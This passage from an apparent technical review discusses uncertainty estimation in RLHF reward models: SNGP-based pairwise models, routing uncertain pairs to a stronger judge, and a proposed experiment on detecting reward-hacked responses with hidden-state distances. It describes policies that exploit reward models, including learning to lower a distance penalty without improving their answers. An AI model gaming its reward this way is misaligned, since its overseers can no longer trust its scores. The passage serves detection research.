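Xu and colleagues, who send uncertain pairs to a stronger judge, also base their uncertainty estimates on distance. They use a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its input, which helps distances between hidden states reflect real differences between inputs. A Gaussian process replaces the usual last layer, and its variance grows with a new input's Euclidean distance from the training data in hidden space (*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, 2022).

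Xu and colleagues' model reads the prompt and two responses together and predicts which response is better. From the hidden state $h$ at the last token, it computes a long list of features $\phi(h)$, each the cosine of a random projection. The uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{1 + c\,\phi(h)^\top P\,\phi(h)},$$

where $c$ is a constant and the matrix $P$ shrinks along directions that the training pairs covered well. This is close to Zhang and colleagues' formula, with $\phi(h)$ in place of $h$.

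The random features make the similarity of two hidden states approximately proportional to $\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2)$. Relative to identical states, the similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.000004 at a distance of 5. At the scale of Puri and Prakash's Llama reward model, where two sound responses were typically about 30 apart, nearly every response would therefore look completely unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues train the network with the Gaussian process already in place, so it can adapt the scale of its hidden states. As in InfoRM, training shapes the geometry that the distance relies on. A mean offset cancels because the similarity depends only on the difference between hidden states, but a rogue dimension would still count in full.

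They trained the model on 6,766 preference pairs. Its uncertainty was higher on two unfamiliar benchmarks than on data like its training set, and its accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. They then sent some of the pairs in RM-Bench to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, choosing them either by uncertainty or at random:

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random |
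|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty clearly helps to find pairs that the judge can correct, but part of the benefit may come from recognising the subject. On mathematics the judge was right 95.7% of the time and the reward model only 59.5%, so sending the judge more mathematics pairs would also beat random choice. The gains for trained policies were smaller. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge handled about 18% of pairs chosen by uncertainty, and 28.5% when it handled a similar share chosen at random. None of these tests used responses labelled as reward-hacked.

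Xu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a single response's reward is ill-defined. Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, two equally good reward models can give a response different rewards and still produce the same preferences. This is a serious objection to measuring uncertainty by the spread of an ensemble's raw scores. It applies less to a Mahalanobis distance, which is computed from the latent vector rather than the reward. Xu and colleagues' pairwise approach takes more computation than an ordinary reward model, since four responses to a prompt require evaluating 12 ordered pairs instead of four single responses.

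A reward model can estimate uncertainty without measuring distance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a model that predicts a mean reward and a standard deviation for each response, and divides the gap between two rewards by their combined standard deviation. The standard deviation can represent how much people disagree about a response, but the formula does not force it to grow far from the training data. *RewardUQ* compares ensembles and Bayesian methods but does not include models of this kind. It recommends starting from a network already tuned for reward modelling, which may matter for distances too, since tuning changes the hidden states.

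### An experiment on ordinary reward models

These results leave open whether a better choice of distance would work in an ordinary reward model. An experiment could test this by training a policy on such a reward model without a penalty and saving its responses at regular intervals. People, or a much stronger reward model, would then rate the responses without seeing the rewards or distances. A response would count as hacked if it had a high reward and a poor rating.

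For each response, the researchers would compute several scores from the hidden state at the scored token:

- Euclidean distance from the reference mean, before and after standardising
- cosine distance, before and after centring
- Mahalanobis distance, with and without length normalisation
- nearest-neighbour distance after whitening, with and without a hub correction
- the word count and the reward itself, as baselines

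The AUROC should measure how well a score separates hacked responses from normal ones produced at the same stage of training, ideally for the same prompts and at similar lengths. Comparing hacked responses with the original model's would be easier, but a score could then do well just by reflecting changes in the policy's style from reinforcement learning.

Testing two more reward models would help to explain InfoRM's results. One would have a 128-coordinate layer but no pull towards a Gaussian, and the other would be an ordinary model with its hidden states reduced to their top 128 principal components. If hacked responses stood out as clearly in both as they do in InfoRM, the smaller number of coordinates would be the likely reason. If they stood out only in InfoRM, the bottleneck's effect on what the network encodes would be the better explanation.

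A score that passes this test could still fail as a penalty, because a policy trained against it can learn to lower the distance without improving its responses. The researchers would have to train new policies with each of the better scores and repeat the ratings. They should keep the reward model fixed throughout, since even a short fine-tuning run can change the distances severalfold.
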